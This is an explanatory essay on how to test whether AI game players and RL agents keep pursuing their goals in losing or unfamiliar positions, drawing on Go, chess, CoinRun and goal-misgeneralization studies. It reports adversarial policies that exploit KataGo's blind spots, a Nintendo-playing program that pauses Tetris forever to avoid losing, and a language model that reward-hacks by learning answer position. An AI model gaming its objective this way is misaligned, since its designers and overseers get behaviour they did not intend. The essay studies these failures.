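In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), writes in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game, the one it lost. Lee then played a brilliant move 78, and AlphaGo responded with a mistake and resigned after 180 moves.

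AlphaGo used a value network to estimate its chance of winning. In the game it lost, the estimate was still about 70 percent at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87, according to a message from Hassabis in WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016). AlphaGo's moves in between are therefore evidence of how well it judged the board, but not of how it played when its own estimate was low.

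Observers found some of AlphaGo's play in this game strange. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* relays a report from the match that some moves looked more like mistakes than strategies. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, also mentions its "strange, losing play" and notes that an earlier version had trained and made its forecasts by playing against itself. AlphaGo therefore probably played as if Lee were another AlphaGo. Against such a strong opponent, few moves in a bad position would offer a real chance, and the differences between them would be small. A program still trying to win could then play weak moves, but so could one that misjudged the position, and the game record alone doesn't show which happened.

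### Go programs that are far ahead or far behind

Go programmers had met this problem years earlier. AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and concentrates on the ones that turn out well. Older programs using this method judged a move by finishing the game many times with partly random moves and counting the wins. Baudiš explains in *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011) that such programs play badly in very good and very bad positions because they maximise the chance of winning and ignore the margin.

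When a program is far ahead, it wins nearly all the simulated games, so a solid move scores barely higher than a pointless one. The program then makes moves that achieve little and gets into dangerous fights it doesn't need. A strong human player with the same lead would defend the remaining weak points and avoid complications.

A narrow lead is not by itself a sign of slack play. Yudkowsky suspected that AlphaGo's early games against Lee looked even to experts because they were judging by visible territory, while AlphaGo needed to win by only half a point. If so, the experts were judging AlphaGo against the wrong goal. Yudkowsky later conceded that the fourth game at least partly undermined this reading. Even slack moves are evidence that a player isn't trying to win only if the player could tell that they made winning less likely.

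Baudiš reports that when a program is far behind, it tends to choose the move that its random simulations misjudge most, which a human opponent can easily refute, when ideally it would set a sophisticated trap. Suppose a move makes a threat that only one of 100 possible replies would stop. Random replies miss it 99 percent of the time, so the program rates the move as excellent, but a competent player would find the right reply at once. This program errs by assuming too weak an opponent, whereas the minimax program assumes one who is too strong. Both can look aimless even though their goal is to win.

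### Imaginary points and real margins

One remedy is to change how the program scores the game internally. In Go, White receives some extra points, known as komi, to compensate for moving second. Baudiš set up the Go program Pachi to adjust the komi in its simulations, but not in the real game, to keep the simulated games roughly even. If Pachi wins fewer than 45 percent of them, it adds another imaginary point to its own score, and if it wins more than 50 percent, it usually takes one away. It can add at most 30 points, and none near the end of the game, so that it can still detect a hopeless position and resign.

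Pachi won 54 percent of even games against a version of itself without this adjustment when it had 3.6 minutes per game, and 59 percent with 20 minutes. The adjustment also helped when Pachi gave a weaker program a head start of several stones. In even games against a different program, GNU Go, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

Suppose Pachi is 20 points behind and gives itself 20 imaginary points. It then tries to lose by less than 20 points instead of trying to win. If it keeps the game close, a later mistake by the opponent is more likely to decide the result, so Pachi wins more often by temporarily aiming for a smaller loss.

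A later program, KataGo, always takes the margin into account. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives its utility for a final margin of *x* points as:

*U*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, *b* is the width of the board and *c* controls how much the margin matters. At the start of each search, KataGo sets *x*₀ to the margin its network predicts.

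Suppose KataGo expects to lose by 30 points on a 19×19 board, and *c* is 0.5. A move that leads to a 30-point loss has a utility of −1, while one that leads to a 20-point loss has about −0.85, so the utility favors the second move. With only the first term, both would be worth −1.

Rewarding the margin alone would be a mistake. A gamble with a 5 percent chance of winning by 100 points and a 95 percent chance of losing by 1 has an average margin of about +4, which is higher than the +0.5 from a certain win by half a point. The arctan curve flattens at large margins, so KataGo gains little from unlikely big wins.

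KataGo also gets more practice in lost positions than AlphaZero did, because it plays its training games to the end, whereas AlphaZero resigned hopeless ones. KataGo does, however, search less and record fewer positions once the losing side's chances have stayed below 5 percent for five turns. About 5 percent of its training games also give one side a head start. If KataGo defends a lost position better than another program, the cause could be its different objective or its extra practice, so the better defense wouldn't show that it is more committed to winning.

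### Chess without a queen

Leela Chess Zero's developers have built versions for "odds" games, in which the program starts without one or more of its pieces. They first used ordinary networks with a setting called Contempt. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, describes this as telling the program that its opponent is, for example, 400 rating points weaker and asking for the moves most likely to beat such a player. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces went missing. When the bishops were missing, the network seemed to evaluate positions as if they were still there, and a better assumption about the opponent could not make up for the unfamiliar positions.

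Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs, says the networks needed between 100,000 and 500,000 training games, typically between a normal Leela network and others that imitate human players. Another project member explains there that the Leela side always started a piece down and the two sides never swapped colours, so the network could learn strong play for one side and human play for the other. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the first specialised network, starting without a knight, won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

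More searching helped the program only up to a point, after which its results in odds games got worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by changing how the program simulates its opponent's replies. An ordinary search increasingly favours the replies that turn out best for the opponent, so the simulated opponent gets stronger as the search continues. Joshi's version stops this shift after a set number of visits to a position. It then samples the opponent's replies at fixed rates, even if they turn out to be bad, while it continues to look for better moves for itself.

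The table shows how often each search won against the same opponent when the program started without its queen.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search with a fallible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

This is the best evidence here that what a player assumes about its opponent can determine how well it fights on. The two searches have the same objective and differ only in how they treat the opponent's replies. The ordinary search was preparing for an opponent much better than the real one, so someone who saw only its results might think that the program tried less hard when it had more time to think.

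The odds programs are also hard for people to beat. In a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, one of them played 31 games without a rook against experienced players, including two international masters. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although the humans had 90 minutes each and the program moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) notes that in every game a human won, the human's accuracy score was at least 97 percent.

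The program often allows a draw by repetition early in the game if the opening has gone well for the human, which looks like giving up. According to the same report, the program assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds, and a draw against that opponent from a worse-than-usual position is a good result. The program might have done better by playing on against the weaker players who actually accepted these draws.

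The program also avoids exchanging pieces, even when keeping them objectively worsens its position, according to an article on Lichess, the website where it plays. Exchanges simplify the game, which usually helps the side with more pieces. A tester who graded these moves with a chess program that assumes perfect play would count them as errors, although they may improve its chance of beating a person.

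The specialised networks had been trained to play a piece down, so these positions were losing but familiar to them. A challenge in early 2026 came closer to testing the program in positions that were both losing and unfamiliar. It started without its queen while its opponent started without a knight, and it used a network trained for games without a rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), it scored over 86 percent in its first 300 games against strong players. At a slightly slower time limit, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of it, by 20 points to 14. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it, and it often aimed for blocked positions where they had trouble using their extra material.

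### Failing to finish a won game

A chess program can also have trouble choosing between winning moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict how the chess program Stockfish would rate each move. Their program plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead. The largest version reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, but it sometimes failed to win when it had an overwhelming advantage.

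When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the checkmate will take. Ruoss and colleagues converted each of these reports to a 100 percent chance of winning. In one game, a smaller version of their network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that would take five. One such choice does no harm, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and may switch to a different plan each turn. The longer the game goes on, the more chances it has to make a mistake and draw or lose.

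The network's training gave it no reason to prefer the quicker checkmate. A perfect player could safely take the slower one, but a player that makes mistakes should finish quickly. If each move carries a 1 percent risk of spoiling the win, a checkmate in three succeeds 97 percent of the time and a checkmate in five 95 percent. A player that makes 50 aimless moves first has only about a 61 percent chance of keeping its winning position. Programmers could make the network prefer faster wins by slightly reducing the value of a win for each move it takes.

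Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when the network and Stockfish both give all five a win probability above 99 percent. This makes the program's play more consistent, but testing it in won positions would then mostly test Stockfish.

### Resigning and pausing

Resigning never improves a player's chance of winning the current game. In a lost position, it makes no difference to the result against a perfect opponent, but it gives up the chance that a weaker opponent will make a mistake. A player whose only goal was to win the game would therefore have no reason to resign against a human.

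People resign because they care about things besides winning, such as their time and energy. Suppose a player values a win at 1 and the effort saved by resigning at 0.05. Resigning makes sense if the chance of winning is 2 percent, but not if it is 10 percent. Resigning at 2 percent fits Barandiaran and Rama's idea of coherent abandonment, because the player gives up for a reason that fits its goals.

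Programs often resign because of a rule their programmers added. When KataGo's developers compare a new network with the current one, they end a game if both sides have put the loser's chance of winning below 5 percent for five turns in a row. Such a rule reflects when the programmers thought a game was no longer worth finishing. A tester can turn the rule off and see how the program plays on.

Some programs can also stop a game from ending. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program to play old Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tended to go up, and treated increases in them as progress. It then tried many sequences of button presses and chose ones that made the numbers go up. In Tetris, it stacked the falling pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed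 pause and never resumed.

The program's pause may not show that it wanted to avoid losing, since in Super Mario Bros. the same program sometimes made Mario jump into a pit. Murphy thought it did this because its objective didn't include the number of lives and it lost little by going back a short distance. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about 1,000 frames, or 16 seconds, when monsters were closing in. Once it found a promising sequence of moves, it resumed and killed three of the monsters.

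The goal "make these numbers go up" fits all three of the program's behaviors, while "avoid losing" fits what it did in Tetris and Bubble Bobble but not its jumps into pits. The program kept pursuing its literal objective even when it was about to lose. It would pass a persistence test for that objective but fail one for playing Tetris well. When a language model is losing at chess, we also have to ask exactly what its goal is.

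### A fair test in a losing position

The result of a game is a poor measure of persistence, because a program can lose to a stronger one, as AlphaGo would to AlphaZero, while playing the best moves it can find. The tester should look at the choice of moves instead, and specify three things in advance:

1. The exact objective. This includes the value of a draw, whether the margin or the length of the game matters, and what it costs to play on instead of resigning.
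2. The opponent the system assumes it is facing. In a game program, the training and search settings may reveal this. Otherwise, the tester can use one fixed opponent and let the system learn its weaknesses first.
3. A difference between the moves that is large enough for the system to detect. For a player that simulates 100 games per move, chances of 30 and 10 percent are far enough apart, but 3 and 1 percent are not.

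Suppose the tester finds ten positions like the earlier example, each with three losing moves, one of which clearly offers the best chance. A system that chose at random would pick the best move in eight or more of them only about 0.3 percent of the time. A score that high would be strong evidence against random choice, but a device that had learned to set traps whenever it was a piece down could also achieve it.

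To check for this, the tester can keep the same positions and change the opponent. A player that knows about the change and is trying to score as many points as possible should set traps for a weak opponent and take an available draw against a strong one. The device would keep setting traps for both.

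## Telling lost ability from a lost or different goal

AlphaGo consistently loses to the stronger program AlphaZero. The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi used this example to criticise a common use of the intentional stance, which is to predict that a system with a goal will achieve it. On that view, AlphaGo would not count as trying to win whenever it played AlphaZero. Shimi pointed out that a bad Go player usually loses too, and seems no less goal-directed than a strong one.

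So there are at least three possible explanations when a system fails in a new state:

- Lost ability: the system still pursues the goal but can't do what the goal requires there.
- Lost goal: the system no longer pursues anything, and its actions come from a fixed rule or from chance.
- Different goal: the system competently pursues something other than the goal it was trained for.

Researchers usually call it a capability failure when a system no longer acts competently towards any goal. A system that fails this way may or may not still be trying to reach its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) turned an agent's view of its surroundings upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. It may still have been trying to reach its targets but steering the wrong way, or it may have been following a rule that gave no useful action for the new images.

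A tester can sometimes tell lost ability from a different goal by giving the system more ability, such as more time to search. If the system was failing for lack of ability, it should get better at the original goal. If it has a different goal, it should get better at that one, and may do worse at the original.

### Shimi's measure of focus

Shimi proposed a measure called focus, meant to capture how hard a system is trying rather than how well it does. The goal is a set of states, and the calculation has three steps.

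1. Define a reward for reaching those states.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train many policies for that reward, with different amounts of training.
3. Find the trained policy that is most like the system's own policy, and measure how far apart they are. If both always take the same action in a given state, one can count the states in which their actions differ.

A small distance means high focus. The collection includes policies with limited training, so a mediocre player can have high focus. For example, a tic-tac-toe player that makes the same mistakes as a half-trained learner would have a distance of 0.

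The measure needs a correction for trivial goals. If the goal is the set of all possible states, every policy achieves it, so every system has the highest possible focus on it. Shimi suggested giving less weight to such goals but did not work out how.

Rohin Shah agreed that goal-directedness shouldn't require full competence, but doubted that this construction captures goal-directedness. Shimi gave SARSA as an example training method. In its simplest form, SARSA keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, so experience in one state doesn't change the estimates for any other. Shah regards the ability to generalise to new states as a key feature of goal-directedness, and policies trained this way lack that ability.

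Shimi had tried to avoid the problem by requiring enough training to cover every state. Shah replied that this penalises ordinary ignorance. Someone who wants to eat sweet things might try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter. The trained policies would avoid the fruit because their training had covered it, so the person would score lower on focus just for being unfamiliar with it. Shimi accepted the example but thought that focus would stay high if such mistakes were rare. They wouldn't be rare in a persistence test, because the tester deliberately chooses unfamiliar states.

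Shah also objected to including every possible learning algorithm. Somebody could write an algorithm that outputs one particular policy whenever the goal is *G* and learns normally for every other goal. That policy would then count as perfectly focused on *G*, however pointless it was.

### Superhuman Go programs that blunder

KataGo plays Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The opponent won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Its moves were legal, but it was not good at Go, and even amateurs could beat it. It won by steering the game into a rare type of position that KataGo misjudges, where KataGo made a mistake that a human would avoid.

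Other superhuman programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning are the most useful evidence about what went wrong. In the games it lost, the estimate was typically above 99 percent for most of the game. Often it collapsed only one move before KataGo lost a large group of stones.

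This looks like lost ability, although KataGo probably never had the ability to judge such positions. A player that was trying to win but wrongly believed its stones were safe would have no reason to defend them. KataGo produced its mistaken estimates during the game and used them to choose its moves, so the false belief is not an excuse invented afterwards.

Careless play from being far ahead is a less likely explanation, because KataGo's objective also rewards a larger winning margin, and losing a large group reduces that margin considerably.

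The effect of extra search supports the same conclusion, because KataGo used the added ability to avoid losing. The opponent's win rate fell to 82 percent when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and to 72 percent with ten million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, but Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search.

The claim that KataGo has a different goal, to make its own estimate as high as possible, doesn't explain why it failed in these positions in particular. That goal would fit the blunders, but it would also fit every other move KataGo makes and the moves of any player that acts on its expectations.

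KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions of the dangerous type. The original opponent soon stopped winning. After more training, that opponent won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions for longer. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small neighbouring areas of the board and combines the results, with a transformer. The table shows how often newly trained opponents beat each defence.

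| Defence | Positions searched per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has a different opponent, so the rows don't show the effect of search by itself. The opponent that won 81 percent of its games won only 4 percent when the defender searched 4,096 positions. The 91 percent result came from a new type of attack, and the others came from variations on the original attack.

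Defending against a known attack took little compute, and each defender in the nine rounds usually beat the opponents it had already met. But variations of the attack that look almost the same to a person could still defeat it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature of the board that amateurs easily learn. In these positions, KataGo's judgement resembles a table with missing entries, but the program as a whole is still playing to win.

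### Competence in the service of another goal

The Go programs failed because they misjudged who was winning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for agents that handle a new situation well but use their skill for the wrong purpose. Their definition has two conditions:

1. The agent earns little of the reward it was trained on in the new environment.
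2. On average, its behaviour there is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking explanations than under a mixture of fixed rules, the comparison that Orseau and colleagues introduced.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" predicts that an agent will keep its skills but pursue a different goal in unfamiliar situations only under two conditions. Its training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other goal, called a proxy, must go together with the reward in training but not afterwards. An agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the intended goal or that gives more frequent guidance. For example, people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for descendants.

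Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

When researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for it much more often. This is striking because an agent that ignored the coin, and ran into it by accident in half of those levels, would have lost only about 1 percent of its reward in training. However, we can't tell from this improvement whether the extra training restored an ability or corrected a goal, since practice also taught KataGo to defend against known attacks.

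Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other environments:

- In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner. With the cheese elsewhere, it went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small area near the corner during training didn't fully solve this, and the agent relied on location until the area was quite large.
- In another version, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, matching colour instead of shape, 89 percent of the time (*n* = 102, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem).
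- In the third, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Choosing the yellow gem is the least clear case of a mistake. Training didn't determine whether the agent should prefer the colour or the shape, so the choice is wrong only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. With the keys, the agent instead overvalued a means to the intended goal. The game displays pictures of the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

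### Did the agent want the coin at all?

An agent in a CoinRun level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

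With that many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trained agent is also better at staying alive, which gives it more opportunities to run into the coin. Armstrong and colleagues therefore looked at individual games. In one, the agent had reached the end of the level and kept jumping against the wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

Making the coin invisible is a better comparison, because the agent keeps all its skills but can't see the coin. Shah and colleagues did this when they replicated the experiment, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues used a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than one that couldn't see it would have. The agent may therefore have been weakly attracted to the coin, but this clearly wasn't what guided it.

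Armstrong and colleagues also report results for ACE, a proprietary method from Aligned AI, the company where two of them worked. ACE compares rewarded situations from training with images from the new levels and produces two guesses at the intended reward. A person picks one by comparing two pictures. After further training with the chosen guess as its reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels and would turn back for a coin it had passed. This suggests that the original agent missed many coins it could have reached, although the ACE agent, unlike the original, had practised in the new levels.

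### Checking the definition

CoinRun has too many possible goals and rules for Langosco and colleagues to calculate the formula in their definition, so they judged the agent's behaviour by watching it. They tested the formula on a 20-by-20 grid, using four kinds of path they generated by hand. As in the triangle results, a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
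|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | over 99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | over 99% |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72.0 | 69.0 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99% |

In each case, the formula correctly classifies a system that goes to the wrong place as an agent and one that has lost its way as a device. But the test was easy because the researchers included every accessible square among the possible goals. They also didn't test learned policies, whose behaviour would probably be messier than a shortest path or random movement.

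### Could it have done what its designers wanted?

Shah and colleagues thought the definition was too broad. An agent might pursue another goal because it cannot pursue the intended one, and they would call that a capability failure. They therefore require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would make it perform the task well. They describe this as a provisional definition.

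The condition is plausible for CoinRun. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level could collect them anywhere, so the network can evidently learn to recognise and reach a coin. The condition is harder to check in another of their examples, where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, it kept following, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

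The agent could see its rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. But following the partner doesn't show whether the agent could have worked out the right order by itself. If it couldn't, following may have been the best strategy it had.

In another example, agents collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step games almost always had monsters around. When these agents played 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. They still collected more apples and fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields, so they had learned something between the intended goal and the wrong one. Agents trained in 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step games.

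Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a task that involved asking for two unknown values and then working out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it produced a question about the value of 6 before giving the answer. They describe its goal as asking at least one question and then giving the answer. A fixed pattern of a question then an answer would explain the behaviour just as well, and they did not compare the two explanations.

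They list InstructGPT only as a possible further case. This language model, trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative even when the information could do harm. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so training may have rewarded this kind of answer. If so, InstructGPT did what it was trained to do, and the designers had specified the wrong goal.

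The researchers designed many of these situations to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often it does.

### When training leaves the goal open

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. They use four quantities, with total reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

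- α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can cost the agent more than *C* of the intended reward.
- β is the share of such levels after training.
- *C* is the size of that cost.
- ε is how far below the best possible average reward an agent can be when training stops.

They prove that if α is no greater than ε, some policy performs well enough in training but pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards, and falls short of the best possible result by more than β*C*. For example, if α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.9 and *C* is 0.8, the shortfall is more than 0.72. They prove only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. In CoinRun, training often produced agents that went for the coin even when ignoring it would have lowered their result by only about 1 percent.

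One proposed way to reduce goal misgeneralization is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best reward anyone could get in a level minus the reward the agent gets. If a mouse ignores cheese that isn't in the corner, levels with cheese elsewhere have high regret, so an adversary seeking high regret will pick those levels until the mouse learns to go for the cheese. An agent that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best reward in any mix of the available levels. In experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than agents trained in the ordinary way, though they did not always avoid it.

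Regret also helps us judge a failure. In a lost position, even the best player gets a low reward, so losing involves no regret. But regret compares a system with a perfect player rather than with the best that system could do, so AlphaGo incurs regret whenever it misses a winning move against AlphaZero, even if it is trying as hard as it can.

Another complication is that an agent's abilities can affect which goals it pursues. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them, and it argues that improving these estimates reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization. Making a good estimate takes skill, and the estimate determines what the agent aims for. An agent that wrongly thought it couldn't get past a monster to a coin might go somewhere else,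 and an observer could easily conclude that it didn't want the coin.

Most of the earlier experiments tested one training history at a time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports tests on 108 agents trained to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Some agents learned one such goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

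To see whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices with the formula:

*P*(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If object A has a score of 2 and object B a score of 1, the agent should reach A first about 73 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The agents had never had to choose between these objects in training, so they could have behaved erratically, but each had a fairly consistent order of preference.

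The agents' preferences depended on their whole training history. After training on a second goal, agents were still somewhat attracted to the features of the first, even when the two goals had nothing in common. If both goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. A single comparison between two objects is evidently a poor guide to what trained agents prefer in general.

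Language models can learn proxies of this kind too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer in the biased training set was always option A. The reward was correct for every question, but the trained model chose answers by position instead of content, and its behaviour also shifted on data it had never trained on.

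### Can a model act intelligently outside its training?

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. KataGo's blunders are benign in this sense, even though an opponent can exploit them. Christiano argued that a model trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network, can behave intelligently only in ways that training has exercised, because a part of the model that never did anything in training would have had no chance to become intelligent.

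The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* broadens this into the conjecture that a well-trained agent won't act intelligently in a situation too unfamiliar for it to pursue the right goal. If that were true, failures in new states would always be capability failures. CoinRun is a counterexample, because the agent kept avoiding monsters and jumping over obstacles after the coin moved. One reply rejects the conjecture for this reason, citing goal misgeneralization.

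Christiano's claim was narrower. When a reader took it to mean that models can't generalise, Christiano explained that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training, which leaves open what they do elsewhere. The CoinRun result is consistent with this, because the coin's position was new but the agent had practised running, jumping and avoiding monsters for millions of steps. Another reply suggests that the goal can fail first because a model relies on different regularities for its skills and its goal, and these may not stop holding at the same point.

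This helps the tester choose better states. They should call for skills the agent already has and change only what the goal requires, as when the coin moves and the obstacles stay the same. If the agent then goes somewhere other than the coin, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

The same discussion contains a proposal to shut a system down automatically whenever its inputs no longer look like its training data. A robot with this safeguard would stop in exactly the states a persistence test uses, and it would stop because of the safeguard rather than its goal. The safeguard might also miss some unfamiliar situations, such as when a factory robot meets a new machine that looks ordinary but contains an AI the robot never learned to deal with.

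### Passing the test with the wrong goal

The CoinRun agent would fail the persistence test if the tester named "collect the coin" as its goal, but the result would be different with other candidate goals.

| Situation | Collect the coin | Touch the end wall | Keep moving right | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Run to the end | Run to the end | Run to the end | Ran to the end |
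| Coin halfway | Go to the coin | Run to the end | Run to the end | Usually ran to the end |
| Agent at the end, coin behind it | Go back | Stay at the wall | Push against the wall | Kept jumping against the wall |
| Agent can pass through the end wall | Look for the coin | Stay at the wall | Go through | Went through |

Langosco and colleagues created the last situation to distinguish between two proxies. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so "keep moving right" predicts its behaviour best.

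They also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and seeing the coin did not noticeably change them. In this kind of training, the critic helps improve the policy, but the trained policy does not use it to choose actions. The critic's estimates are therefore weaker evidence of the agent's goal than KataGo's estimates are of KataGo's goal, since KataGo's estimates directly influence its moves. A tester who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

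The agent apparently passed the test for a goal that nobody intended, moving right, but it could equally have been following a fixed rule to press right and jump when something is in the way. Such a rule would produce much of the same behaviour, so CoinRun is better evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin than that it was pursuing anything else.

The mouse that ignores the cheese is a stronger case. Each maze is different, so no fixed sequence of moves leads to the upper right corner, and the mouse sometimes has to move away from the corner to get there. If we assume its goal is to reach the corner, we can predict its route in mazes it has never seen, whether or not there is cheese in the corner. The persistence test therefore gives good reason to call this mouse an agent, even though it fails at the only task its designers rewarded.

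## What passing the test shows about the inside of a system

An observer can predict the maze mouse's route without knowing whether anything inside the mouse represents the upper right corner or plans a way there. People who study agency disagree about how much that question matters.

### Behaviour or mechanism

On the behaviourist view, a system has a goal if the goal predicts what it does across a wide enough range of situations, and there is no further fact to look for inside it. Dennett's phrase "whatever its innards" expresses this view. The best argument for it starts from the fact that people attributed goals to each other, mostly correctly, for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was. Two systems that act alike in every possible situation also have the same effects on everyone around them, so somebody deciding which to trust with a power station has no reason to prefer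 either. A definition that requires an explicitly represented goal is also hard to apply, and might exclude people, because nobody can say with confidence what a human brain explicitly represents.

On the cognitive view, agency requires a particular kind of processing. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, for example, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Richard Ngo's criteria, which include planning, also concern how a system thinks. The best argument for this view is that no tester can observe every situation. Two systems may behave the same way in every situation tested and differently in the next, and their internal mechanisms determine what each will do there. Behaviour also depends on both goals and abilities, so a weak chess player and a strong one who is trying to lose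 may make the same moves. Knowing how each player chooses those moves would show which is which.

### A table that covers every test

The table program for tic-tac-toe failed when the rules changed, but a programmer could fix that by adding a second list of moves for the reversed game. The same trick works against any test:

1. A test contains a finite number of states.
2. For any finite number of states, someone could write a table with the right move for each.
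3. So a system can pass any test without planning, and without a model of the world or a stored goal.

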